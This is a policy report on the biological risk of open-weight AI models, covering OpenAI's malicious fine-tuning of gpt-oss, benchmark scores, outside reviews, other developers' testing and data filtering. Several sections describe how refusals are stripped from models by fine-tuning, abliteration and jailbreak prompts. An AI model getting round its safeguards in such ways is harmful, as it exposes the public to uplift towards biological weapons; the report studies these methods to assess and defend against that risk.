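ProtocolQA consists of 108 short-answer questions about published laboratory procedures. Each question describes a procedure altered to include a serious error, along with the bad result, and the model has to work out how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. OpenAI reports a consensus score of 54% and a median score of 42% for these experts. Wallace and colleagues also use 54% but call it the 80th percentile, so it isn't clear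 which human performance the figure represents.

Gryphon Free Response, which OpenAI built with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, contains the questions that the released model refused. They require long written answers on five stages of making a biological threat, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Another AI model, whose grading OpenAI had checked against a biosecurity expert's, grades the answers using detailed rubrics. Human experts score about 20%, a figure OpenAI treats as approximate.

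OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific also wrote a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure, and finding others would require tracking down the scientists who wrote the relevant papers. The questions have never been published, so models can't have memorised them. The consensus expert score, which takes the answer experts chose most often on each question, is 80%. An expert at the 80th percentile scores 63%.

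The newest test, TroubleshootingBench, resembles ProtocolQA but avoids procedures that a model could have read online. Scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changing several steps if the original came from a publication. They then invented realistic mistakes and their consequences. OpenAI kept 52 procedures after review. Twelve other experts with PhDs answered one question on each, and their 80th percentile score was 36.4%. Even good scientists therefore get most of these questions wrong, probably because few people know any given procedure.

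### What the scores showed

Wallace and colleagues report the scores below, in percent. The second, third and fourth rows show the same model at successive stages of the malicious fine-tuning.

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
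| Browsing added | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology training added | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 80 | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The tuned model was far better at explaining than at troubleshooting. It scored more than three times as high as the experts on the Gryphon questions. It solved the equivalent of about 30 of the 108 ProtocolQA questions, compared with 58 for the experts, and about 13 of the 52 TroubleshootingBench questions, compared with 19 for a good expert. So by August 2025 a model that anyone could download could supply a lot of the written knowledge behind a biological threat, but it was still much worse than a specialist at helping with failed experiments.

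Most of the improvement came from removing the refusals and adding the browser. Removing the refusals raised the Gryphon score from zero to 62.5%, and browsing raised the tacit knowledge score by more than eight points. The specialised biology training then added 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. Over the whole process, ProtocolQA rose by less than two points and TroubleshootingBench by less than three. OpenAI's parallel exercise on hacking produced even smaller gains, because the unmodified model never refused those tasks and a browser seldom helped with them.

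Small differences in the table don't mean much. The ProtocolQA score fell by four points, for no obvious reason, when OpenAI removed the refusals, and the researchers warn that some of their results have margins of error several points wide. In their text, Wallace and colleagues place the tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge and behind it on the other three tests. The scores in their figure put it one point behind on tacit knowledge too, and OpenAI also names o3 as the highest scorer in the model card. Either way, the two models are practically level on tacit knowledge and the Gryphon questions, but o3 is clearly better on the two troubleshooting tests.

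Whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier for open models depends on the test. OpenAI concludes that it did not do so significantly, because on most tests some existing open model came close to the tuned gpt-oss. This is right for tacit knowledge, where Kimi K2 was one point behind, and for the Gryphon questions, where DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were ahead. On ProtocolQA, the next best open model was four points behind. On TroubleshootingBench, the gap was seven points, or about four questions in 52, so the tuned gpt-oss scored roughly 40% higher than the next best open model. Four questions is a small difference, but OpenAI designed this test to get closest to real bench experience.

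### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also hired SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, to run external tests of the model. SecureBio's written tests covered practical virology, basic molecular biology methods and the handling of particular human pathogens, and included very specialised questions that only a few experts could answer. Some virology questions depend on laboratory photographs, which gpt-oss can't process, so all the models in that comparison took a version with 101 text-only questions.

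On these tests, Wallace and colleagues found that the tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3. It scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing on three of the four tests, but lower on the virology test. SecureBio also set longer design problems and tasks for AI agents, and had people probe the models by hand. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the tuned gpt-oss remained below o3 in reliability and depth but was generally better than DeepSeek's model. OpenAI adds that the browsing set-up for DeepSeek's model made the comparison with that model somewhat uncertain, and that Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking had since become competitive with the tuned gpt-oss.

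### Majority voting and less biology data

An attacker can ask a model the same question many times and keep the most common answer. This often helps on reasoning problems, because the correct answer tends to recur more often than any single wrong one. OpenAI tried it on the tacit knowledge test and found no improvement with more attempts. A plausible explanation is that repeated asking can't supply an obscure fact the model doesn't know.

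OpenAI had also roughly halved the share of biology in the text gpt-oss was first trained on and filtered out some hazardous material. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had seen considerably more biology. The reduction therefore does not seem to have weakened the model enough to give developers an easy safeguard that fine-tuning could not remove. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, and it shows little about removing dangerous topics completely, which other researchers have studied in controlled experiments.

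### Objections to the test

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals' models. The tuned gpt-oss did not refuse requests, and it had a browser and extra biology training. On the internal tests, the three Chinese models had no browser or extra training, and OpenAI used jailbreak prompts to get past their refusals. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fine-tune every model, and argue that the mismatch mostly gives gpt-oss the advantage. This is a good argument about marginal risk, because if an untuned Kimi K2 nearly equals a tuned gpt-oss on tacit knowledge, a tuned Kimi K2 would probably equal or beat it. It is less reassuring about absolute risk, because it implies that models already in circulation could be made more dangerous than their scores in the table suggest.

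OpenAI may also have missed the worst case for gpt-oss itself. The researchers write that their training sets were fairly small and had gaps, that they gave the model only simple tools, and that putting the filtered-out documents back into its training might have helped it further. The Safety Advisory Group answered that OpenAI used some of the best training methods in the industry, which few attackers could match. That was probably true in August 2025, but attackers can return to the same weights for years after the release, with better methods and cheaper chips. On outside advice, OpenAI spelled out what a less well-funded attacker could afford, but it put off estimating future costs.

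The scenario also leaves out retraining by legitimate companies. METR (2025), a research non-profit that reviewed the method for OpenAI, gives the example of a biology start-up that substantially retrains gpt-oss for its own work and then publishes the result. An attacker could download the improved model without paying for the retraining. The example seems plausible, since OpenAI released gpt-oss partly so that companies could customise it.

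None of the four internal tests took place in a laboratory. Wallace and colleagues describe most of them as harmless stand-ins for the steps where an attacker is likely to get stuck. Such tests can overstate the danger, because a novice with a correct written answer may still be unable to carry it out. The model also cannot read images, which limits its usefulness, since much laboratory work involves judging how something looks. But the tests can understate the danger too. OpenAI compared the model with experts, whereas High capability depends on how much the model helps a novice. A model that troubleshoots half as well as a specialist could greatly help someone with no specialist to ask. Comparing novices with and without the model would measure this help directly, but such studies are slow and expensive.

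The strongest objection, which Wallace and colleagues raise themselves, is that small increases in risk add up over successive releases. They write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach High capability, or even Critical, the next level up, without any single large step. On TroubleshootingBench, the best earlier open model scored 18.4% and the tuned gpt-oss scored 25.7%. Two more steps of that size would bring an open model to about 40%, past the 36.4% that represents a good expert's score.

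The researchers expect this to become a practical problem. If progress continues at a similar pace, they write, even small open models may reach High capability, and developers will need ways to stop users from retraining models for harmful purposes, along with better public defences against biological threats. Scores have kept rising. SecureBio now publishes results for models from nine companies on a dashboard, and reports that frontier models have surpassed its human-expert baselines. That finding covers leading models in general, but open models have tended to follow them.

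### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to check its method before the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish an account of its part, which appeared in October 2025. METR says that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to delete a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, which the company considered confidential. The deleted passage concerned OpenAI's criteria for High capability.

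OpenAI asked the reviewers only for ways to get more dangerous capability out of the model or to test it better, and the suggestions had to be ones it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, to which OpenAI had already applied the method. They also had a question-and-answer session with the researchers, which lasted an hour according to the model card. OpenAI then took their advice into account when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b.

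METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. If o3 was below High largely because of ProtocolQA, a faulty version of the test could also have led to the wrong conclusion about gpt-oss. An earlier version had overstated models' scores. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added training material closer to what ProtocolQA measures, which made the worst-case estimate more credible.

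On three other urgent points, OpenAI described its assumed attacker more precisely, separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability, and showed how scores changed with repeated attempts. METR counts the point about repeated attempts as done, although it had asked for results on the biology and hacking tests and OpenAI supplied them for only one test.

The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR considers it only partly met. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that takes in test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR would like developers to publish thresholds and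 keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that developers show updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests.

The human baselines alone don't show whether the tuned gpt-oss reached High capability. It scored 75.7% on tacit knowledge, above the 63% of an expert at the 80th percentile but below the experts' consensus of 80%, so it passes or fails depending on which baseline OpenAI uses. It far exceeded the experts on the Gryphon questions and fell well short of them on both troubleshooting tests. A company that counted any two passes as High could conclude from the same table that the model was High. OpenAI's conclusion that it was not is reasonable if troubleshooting is what holds novices back, and there are good grounds for thinking so, but outsiders can't check whether the company applied a rule it had set beforehand.

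The two organisations' tallies of the advice don't quite agree. OpenAI writes that it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all its reviewers, including nine of 12 urgent ones. METR understands this to mean that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's own 17, yet the figures in METR's summary table add up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more capability out of the model | 7 | 5 |
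| More tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

Counting the partly met request about criteria would bring the total to nine, which may explain the difference. OpenAI adopted most of the advice on strengthening the fine-tuning but did not run most of the further tests requested.

The model card also lists three urgent recommendations that OpenAI turned down, without saying who made them. One was to stop using ProtocolQA in decisions about High capability because it is an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same signal. The reviewers therefore disagreed about the test, and much of the case for placing the tuned gpt-oss below High depends on it.

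### What the test contributed to the release

The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability in biology even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI then released the model and published the paper on the same day. In it, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model", a modest claim that allows for other reasons. The model card describes some of the benefits, such as cheap and private access to medical reasoning in poorer countries, but the fine-tuning experiment did not measure benefits of that kind.

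The summary ends differently in the paper's version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Wallace and colleagues write that the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from releasing gpt-oss is limited, and they no longer mention the decision to release it. The new wording is closer to what the experiment can support because it is a claim about marginal risk, which the comparison with other open models directly addresses. The decision also depended on how much total risk OpenAI was willing to accept.

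## What other US developers tested before releasing weights in 2025

Judging by their public reports, other American developers that published weights in 2025 ran much less demanding biological tests than OpenAI did. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported fine-tuning it for harmful use before release. Some developers tested for chemical and biological risk, but they tested the version they were about to publish.

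### What the developers reported

Tampering means changing a model to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities, and malicious fine-tuning is one way to do it. To find out how many developers test for tampering, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten model families released in 2025. They chose the most popular family from each of the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads, as of 15 October 2025, among those that had released a general-purpose model that year. Five of the ten families were American: OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4.

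Only OpenAI reported a tampering test. None of the ten organisations mentioned training a model to resist tampering, or giving a small group access before publishing the weights. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind. Their accounts ranged from a sentence or two to a dedicated section from IBM, and some described later safety training rather than the removal of hazardous text at the start. The researchers warn that a developer may have done work it didn't write up.

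Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). According to its technical report, Google tested the models' knowledge of biological, radiological and nuclear hazards with its own multiple-choice questions, and their knowledge of chemical hazards with a set from outside researchers. Google concluded that the models had little knowledge in these areas, but did not publish the scores. For an open model, this kind of test is more informative than counting refusals, but it can't show what knowledge further training might add.

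Meta published two Llama 4 models in April. In a passage of the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, Meta lists chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons among its critical risk areas. It also describes regular red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, "via adversarial prompting". Meta also used expert-designed tests to judge whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help someone plan or carry out a chemical or biological attack. That is the right question, but Meta published no scores. Adversarial prompting also leaves the model unchanged, while anyone who downloads the weights can alter them.

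Microsoft put Phi-4's weights on Hugging Face in January 2025. Its in-house red team had attacked the model with jailbreaks, disguised requests and long conversations intended to wear down its refusals. This was a general search for harmful answers and had the same limitation as Meta's prompting.

xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August, about a year after the Grok 2 models first appeared as a closed service. The download page has instructions for running the model and a licence, but no safety results. In the same week, xAI published a model card for its newer closed model, Grok 4, with scores on biology tests and a description of filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. So xAI published more biological safety information about the model it could still control than about the one it was giving away. Perhaps it considered a year-old model harmless, which may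 well have been right, but it gave outsiders nothing with which to check.

| Model | Weights published | Chemical and biological testing reported | Test of a tampered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | January 2025 | General red teaming for harmful answers | None reported |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 2025 | Multiple-choice knowledge tests; knowledge judged low | None reported |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 2025 | Expert-designed tests and red teaming; no scores | None reported |
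| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | August 2025 | None on the download page | None reported |

### Whether more testing was a reasonable thing to ask

The best excuse for skipping a tampering test is that these models did not need one. Google keeps the weights of its leading Gemini models private, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, classes Gemma as non-frontier in its comparison of AI companies, *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025). If a model knows little about pathogens and stronger open models are already available, an attacker has little reason to spend money improving it. OpenAI's tampering test also required specialised biology data, outside reviewers and a lot of its researchers' time, which a smaller developer might not have.

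Most of the rise in gpt-oss's scores came from removing its refusals and adding a browser, so a much cheaper test than OpenAI's would have captured a large part of what it found. Any company that can train Llama 4 can train the refusals out of a copy and run its biology tests again. Casper and colleagues note that tampering can take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even with models that withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Cost is therefore a weak reason for Meta, Google, Microsoft or xAI to have skipped this simpler test.

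It's harder to say what a good result on such a test would prove. There is no standard procedure, and the outcome depends heavily on the training data and settings that the tester picks. A safeguard that survives one kind of tampering can fail against another. Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tests, developers could add superficial safeguards that look good in an evaluation and give way soon afterwards. They found that developers of tamper-resistant methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas the best method lasted only several hundred steps of training when other researchers attacked it. (An example and a step aren't the same unit, but the gap is still large.)

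A tampering test doesn't make a model safer. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI released gpt-oss without tamper-resistant safeguards, despite having tested it more thoroughly than any other developer tested its own models. But OpenAI at least had an estimate of how dangerous its model could become, and the other developers reported none.

### Evo 2 and the viruses left out

Open models that matter for biology also include models trained on DNA instead of text. The non-profit Arc Institute released one, Evo 2, in February 2025 with NVIDIA and several universities. Evo 2 was trained on about 9.3 trillion nucleotides from across the tree of life. It predicts what comes next in a DNA sequence, and researchers can use those predictions to propose new sequences or judge whether a mutation is likely to be harmful. Arc published the weights, code and training data, so Evo 2 is much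 more open than Llama or gpt-oss.

Refusal training makes little sense for a model of this kind, since it doesn't hold conversations and its inputs are mostly strings of DNA letters. Arc instead left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants), but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Its researchers then tested the finished model to check that the omission had worked. The model was bad at predicting the excluded sequences, and did about as well as chance at predicting how mutations would affect proteins from human viruses.

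Excluding human viruses from Evo 2's training data makes the model less useful to people who work on vaccines and antiviral drugs. The exclusion also only helps until someone trains the model on the missing data. Later in 2025, Boyi Wei and colleagues found that current filtering of biological models may not be very effective, because further training could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases. They also found signs that the model already contained some useful information about the excluded viruses. James Black and colleagues reported that, with further training, Evo 2 recovered part of its missing ability and could apply it to viruses it had not seen, although its performance on one of the more worrying tasks was only modestly better than chance. The exclusion does seem to hinder casual users, but someone with training data and some skill in machine learning can get past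 a good part of it.

Results from language models are more encouraging. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing text about a whole field of science or engineering gives a model fairly durable protection, while removing a narrow scientific topic does not. This is plausibly because a model that has learned nearly everything around a gap needs little help to fill it. Evo 2's gap may have been narrow, since the model had learned from an enormous range of other organisms, including viruses that infect bacteria.

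Kyle O'Brien, one of that paper's lead authors, and his colleagues built a filter for text about biological threats that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Models trained on the filtered text resisted thousands of steps of later fine-tuning. The filter also removed many harmless documents, which would probably bother a company selling a model to biologists. The models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a document containing the answers. A filtered model may therefore be able to answer more of these questions with a search tool than without one, although Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks background in a field can search as well as one that has it.

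### Meta's rules for withholding weights

In February 2025 Meta, the American company most closely identified with open models, published its conditions for keeping a model closed. Its Frontier AI Framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta's staff start with outcomes they consider catastrophic, such as people with low or moderate skill obtaining known biological or chemical weapons. They then work out threat scenarios, or ways someone could cause those outcomes, and assess how much a model would help.

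- **Moderate risk.** The model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario. Meta can release it, with suitable safeguards.
- **High risk.** The model gives significant uplift but would not enable anyone to carry out a whole scenario. Meta does not release it, and restricts it to a core research team while trying to bring the risk down.
- **Critical risk.** The model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the way it plans to deploy the model. Meta stops development and limits access to a small number of experts.

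Meta's rule is clearer than anything in the AI Action Plan. Under version 1.1 of its framework, Meta decides which tests to run before release based on whether it plans internal deployment, a limited release or a full release. The tests can include studies that measure uplift directly. Basing tests on the release type ought to lead to stricter treatment of open models, because their users can delete any filter.

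The framework also has Meta account for tools that an attacker might add to a model, so the tests should cover more than the model alone. But adding tools is different from retraining, and the Llama 4 card gives no indication that Meta tested a retrained copy. The definition of critical risk also includes the word "uniquely", so a dangerous Meta model would not meet it if a rival's open model could already enable the same attack. The high-risk level is more useful for open releases because a model can reach it without enabling an entire attack. But Meta's staff judge what counts as significant uplift, and Meta bears the commercial cost if they decide to withhold a model.

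Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, became more cautious in public about open-source AI in summer 2025. In July 2024 he had argued in an open letter that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives, partly because many people could examine it. On 30 July 2025, a week after the White House published the AI Action Plan, he wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He made clear that Meta no longer intended to publish everything it built, but he didn't withdraw support for open models, and he named no test or threshold. His letter shouldn't be read as a response to biological risk in particular.

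Business reasons also affected what Meta published. *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*, by the analyst firm Constellation Research, says Meta had seemed to turn to closed models to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. It attributes the return to open weights in August 2026 to the rising cost of running AI and to companies' wish for more control over their models. A safety rule can prevent a release Meta wants to make, but it doesn't explain why Meta wanted to close its models one year and open them the next.

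### RAND's count of 37 model families

A larger review, published by RAND in May 2026, found that thorough testing was still rare. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly use evaluations designed for closed models, which miss the particular risks of open ones. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" and use them to assess how developers evaluated open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, one met all four criteria and most met none.

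The one family is probably gpt-oss, which an earlier survey by Casper and colleagues found to be the only leading open model with a reported tampering test. Stephen Casper also co-wrote the RAND review, so the two papers are likely to use similar standards. This strengthens the inference, but it also means the papers aren't fully independent evidence about the industry. The RAND sample runs about six months beyond the earlier survey, so the family could instead be a model released in early 2026.

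If that model is gpt-oss, no other developer in the review matched OpenAI's example in the nine months after OpenAI published it. Developers had an outline of the method, and most could have run a cheaper version. One possible reason, according to Casper and colleagues, is that private companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models, partly because enough tampering will defeat any safeguard. A developer that tests and finds a problem may also have to give up a release that its competitors would make without testing.

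### Muse Glimmer in August 2026

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026 under a licence that allows almost any use (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The model has 30 billion parameters, and Meta made it by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger model, the closed Muse Spark. One compressed version fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, so it runs on a good home computer. This compression lowers average accuracy on 15 common tests by 1%, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed versions.

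By then Meta had a new set of rules, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta writes that Muse Glimmer falls outside its definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's safety staff assessed it anyway, "as a matter of prudence". They ran new chemistry and biology tests, compared the results with two open models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, and with Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K3, and rated Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological risk moderate or lower. They inferred the same rating for hacking and loss of control (an AI system escaping human oversight) from Muse Spark's.

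| Test, score in percent | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Practical virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge (WMDP) | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 |

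Meta concludes that Muse Glimmer is about level with models of its size and weaker than larger open ones, and so "unlikely to materially enable new threats upon release". The scores bear this out. Kimi K3 is ahead on all six tests, and Muse Glimmer leads its size class on only two of them. One of those two is ProtocolQA, though, where it comes within two points of Kimi K3. Troubleshooting was the ability that OpenAI relied on most when it judged gpt-oss to be below High capability. (Meta's and OpenAI's ProtocolQA scores can't be compared directly, because OpenAI used a harder short-answer version.)

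This is an argument about marginal risk, and its usual weakness is that the next developer can make the same argument by pointing to Muse Glimmer. The virology score is less reassuring on its own. In a 2025 study by the test's creators, expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit each person's speciality. If Meta scored its models in the same way, a model that runs on a home computer now does considerably better than that. However, the test is only written, and Meta also tested the specific bottlenecks that would stop a real attacker. Those results were moderate or lower too, but the card gives only the rating.

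The card is a clear improvement on Llama 4's because it publishes the scores, the comparison models and the risk level that Meta assigned. It shows no change in testing for tampering. Meta describes the full-precision weights as being for "fine-tuning and research", but the card doesn't mention testing a copy fine-tuned for harm or removing the model's refusals before the biology tests. It refers readers to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* for its methods.

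The exemption could become more important than the missing test. Muse Glimmer fell outside the framework because it was weaker than Meta's own closed model, Muse Spark. If the threshold for "Frontier AI" rises with each new version of Muse Spark, a future open model could be more capable than today's Muse Spark and still be exempt. Meta would then be assessing it out of prudence, since its own rules would not require it. Constellation Research reports that Meta has also said it will publish an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta would have difficulty exempting that model on the grounds that it is weaker than Muse Spark.

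## How much biological risk an open release adds

Meta's comparison of Muse Glimmer with other open models doesn't show how dangerous those models already are. That depends on three factors, listed from the strongest evidence to the weakest: how close open models have come to the closed models that worry their own developers, how long safeguards last after release, and how much a model's knowledge helps someone do laboratory work.

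### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than the highest-scoring open model. This method favors open models because it counts them as having caught up even when their scores are slightly lower. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

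The true gap is probably longer than Epoch's four months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. The gap also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking as of October 2026. None of these estimates is specific to biology.

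A short lag between closed and open models matters because the companies behind the leading closed models treat them as potentially dangerous. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High capability in biology since summer 2025, at first as a precaution. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing how models refuse dangerous biology questions, reports that OpenAI kept this classification for GPT-5.5. Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and new kinds of weapon.

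Epoch's scores allow a rough comparison between OpenAI's ratings and the open models:

| Model | Weights | Released | Epoch's index | OpenAI's biology rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Closed | April 2025 | 147.3 | Below High |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | August 2025 | 140.8 | Below High |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 | High, as a precaution |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | Open | April 2026 | 151.6 | – |
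| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April 2026 | 158.2 | High |

Kimi K2.6, an open model, slightly outscored GPT-5 about eight months after GPT-5 came out. It had therefore reached the level of general ability at which OpenAI was already taking extra precautions.

That doesn't make Kimi K2.6 High in biology, because each score has a margin of error of several points and the index covers many subjects. A general score can also be a poor guide to what a model could do in biology after tampering. OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was almost level with o3 on tacit knowledge, although the ordinary gpt-oss-120b is more than six points behind o3 on the index. OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High without firm evidence that it met the definition. Still, a developer that publishes a model at this level can't assume it is below High without testing, and Paskov and colleagues found that few developers of open models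 test in a way that suits an open release.

GPT-5.5 is more capable still. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions in April 2026, with OpenAI's biology filter switched off, and they beat every human expert score on SecureBio's written tests. Their results on longer tasks for AI agents were strong but less conclusive. If open models trail by four to eight months, one would match GPT-5.5's general ability between August and December 2026. High scores on written tests need careful interpretation, though. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks, which are thought most relevant to real-world risk.

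### What happens to the safeguards after release

OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 to the public with refusals, filters and monitoring. An open model of the same ability would have only its refusals, which users can remove. In an October 2026 interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra said her team had evaluated several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were "quite comparable to those of frontier models" and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She didn't name the models or give prices or scores, so it is hard to know how close their capabilities were to those of frontier models. Casper and colleagues agree that removing safeguards costs little.

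CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports more specific figures from the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism. The non-profit gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make, and scored each model out of 100 on how consistently it refused. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97. It scored about 3 after "abliteration", which cancels the pattern in a model's weights that makes it refuse, without further training. Free tools can do this to a small model in minutes. Many people wouldn't need the tools, because Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards.

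The group acknowledges that its score measures whether a model provides the requested information, not whether a person could act on it. A small model that answers every question about pathogens will probably get many of them wrong. Refusals matter much more for a model at GPT-5's level, because it can answer more of those questions correctly.

Some open models will answer dangerous biology questions without any tampering. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from 10 developers. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous biology prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Tech Against Terrorism found that unmodified open and closed models scored about the same, but the results may differ because the two groups asked different kinds of questions. Some of Tech Against Terrorism's prompts began with the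 user announcing that he was a terrorist, which makes refusal easy, whereas a dangerous biology question can look much like a student's.

Tse and colleagues write that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user can make to a model. These include compressing the model or merging it with another, which hobbyists do for innocent reasons. A newer method locks the weights of a DNA model, making ordinary fine-tuning less effective at restoring restricted abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that informed attackers still recovered some of those abilities. Guerra thinks it's unclear whether anyone will ever make a model tamper-resistant.

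She also points out that people can get around closed models' safeguards, so an open release adds only the risk beyond what closed models already pose. A good part of that added risk comes from the developer's inability to detect misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported accounts and strengthened its safeguards. The developer of an open model would not have seen that use. Open weights can also make closed models easier to attack, because attackers may use them to find flaws that similar closed models share, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

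### Leaving the knowledge out

Since refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might do better to publish a model that was never trained on the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien and his colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text about biological threats out of the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The models were otherwise alike, so the researchers could attribute differences in performance to the filter. The filtered models performed much worse on the topics used as proxies for biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

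O'Brien and his colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats, equivalent to roughly 2,000 books. The models still showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training had generally failed to last more than a few dozen steps.

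OpenAI saw no such effect when it roughly halved the biology in gpt-oss's training text and compared the model with o4-mini. Casper and colleagues suggest that the effect of filtering may depend on how the developer does it. They say precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed.

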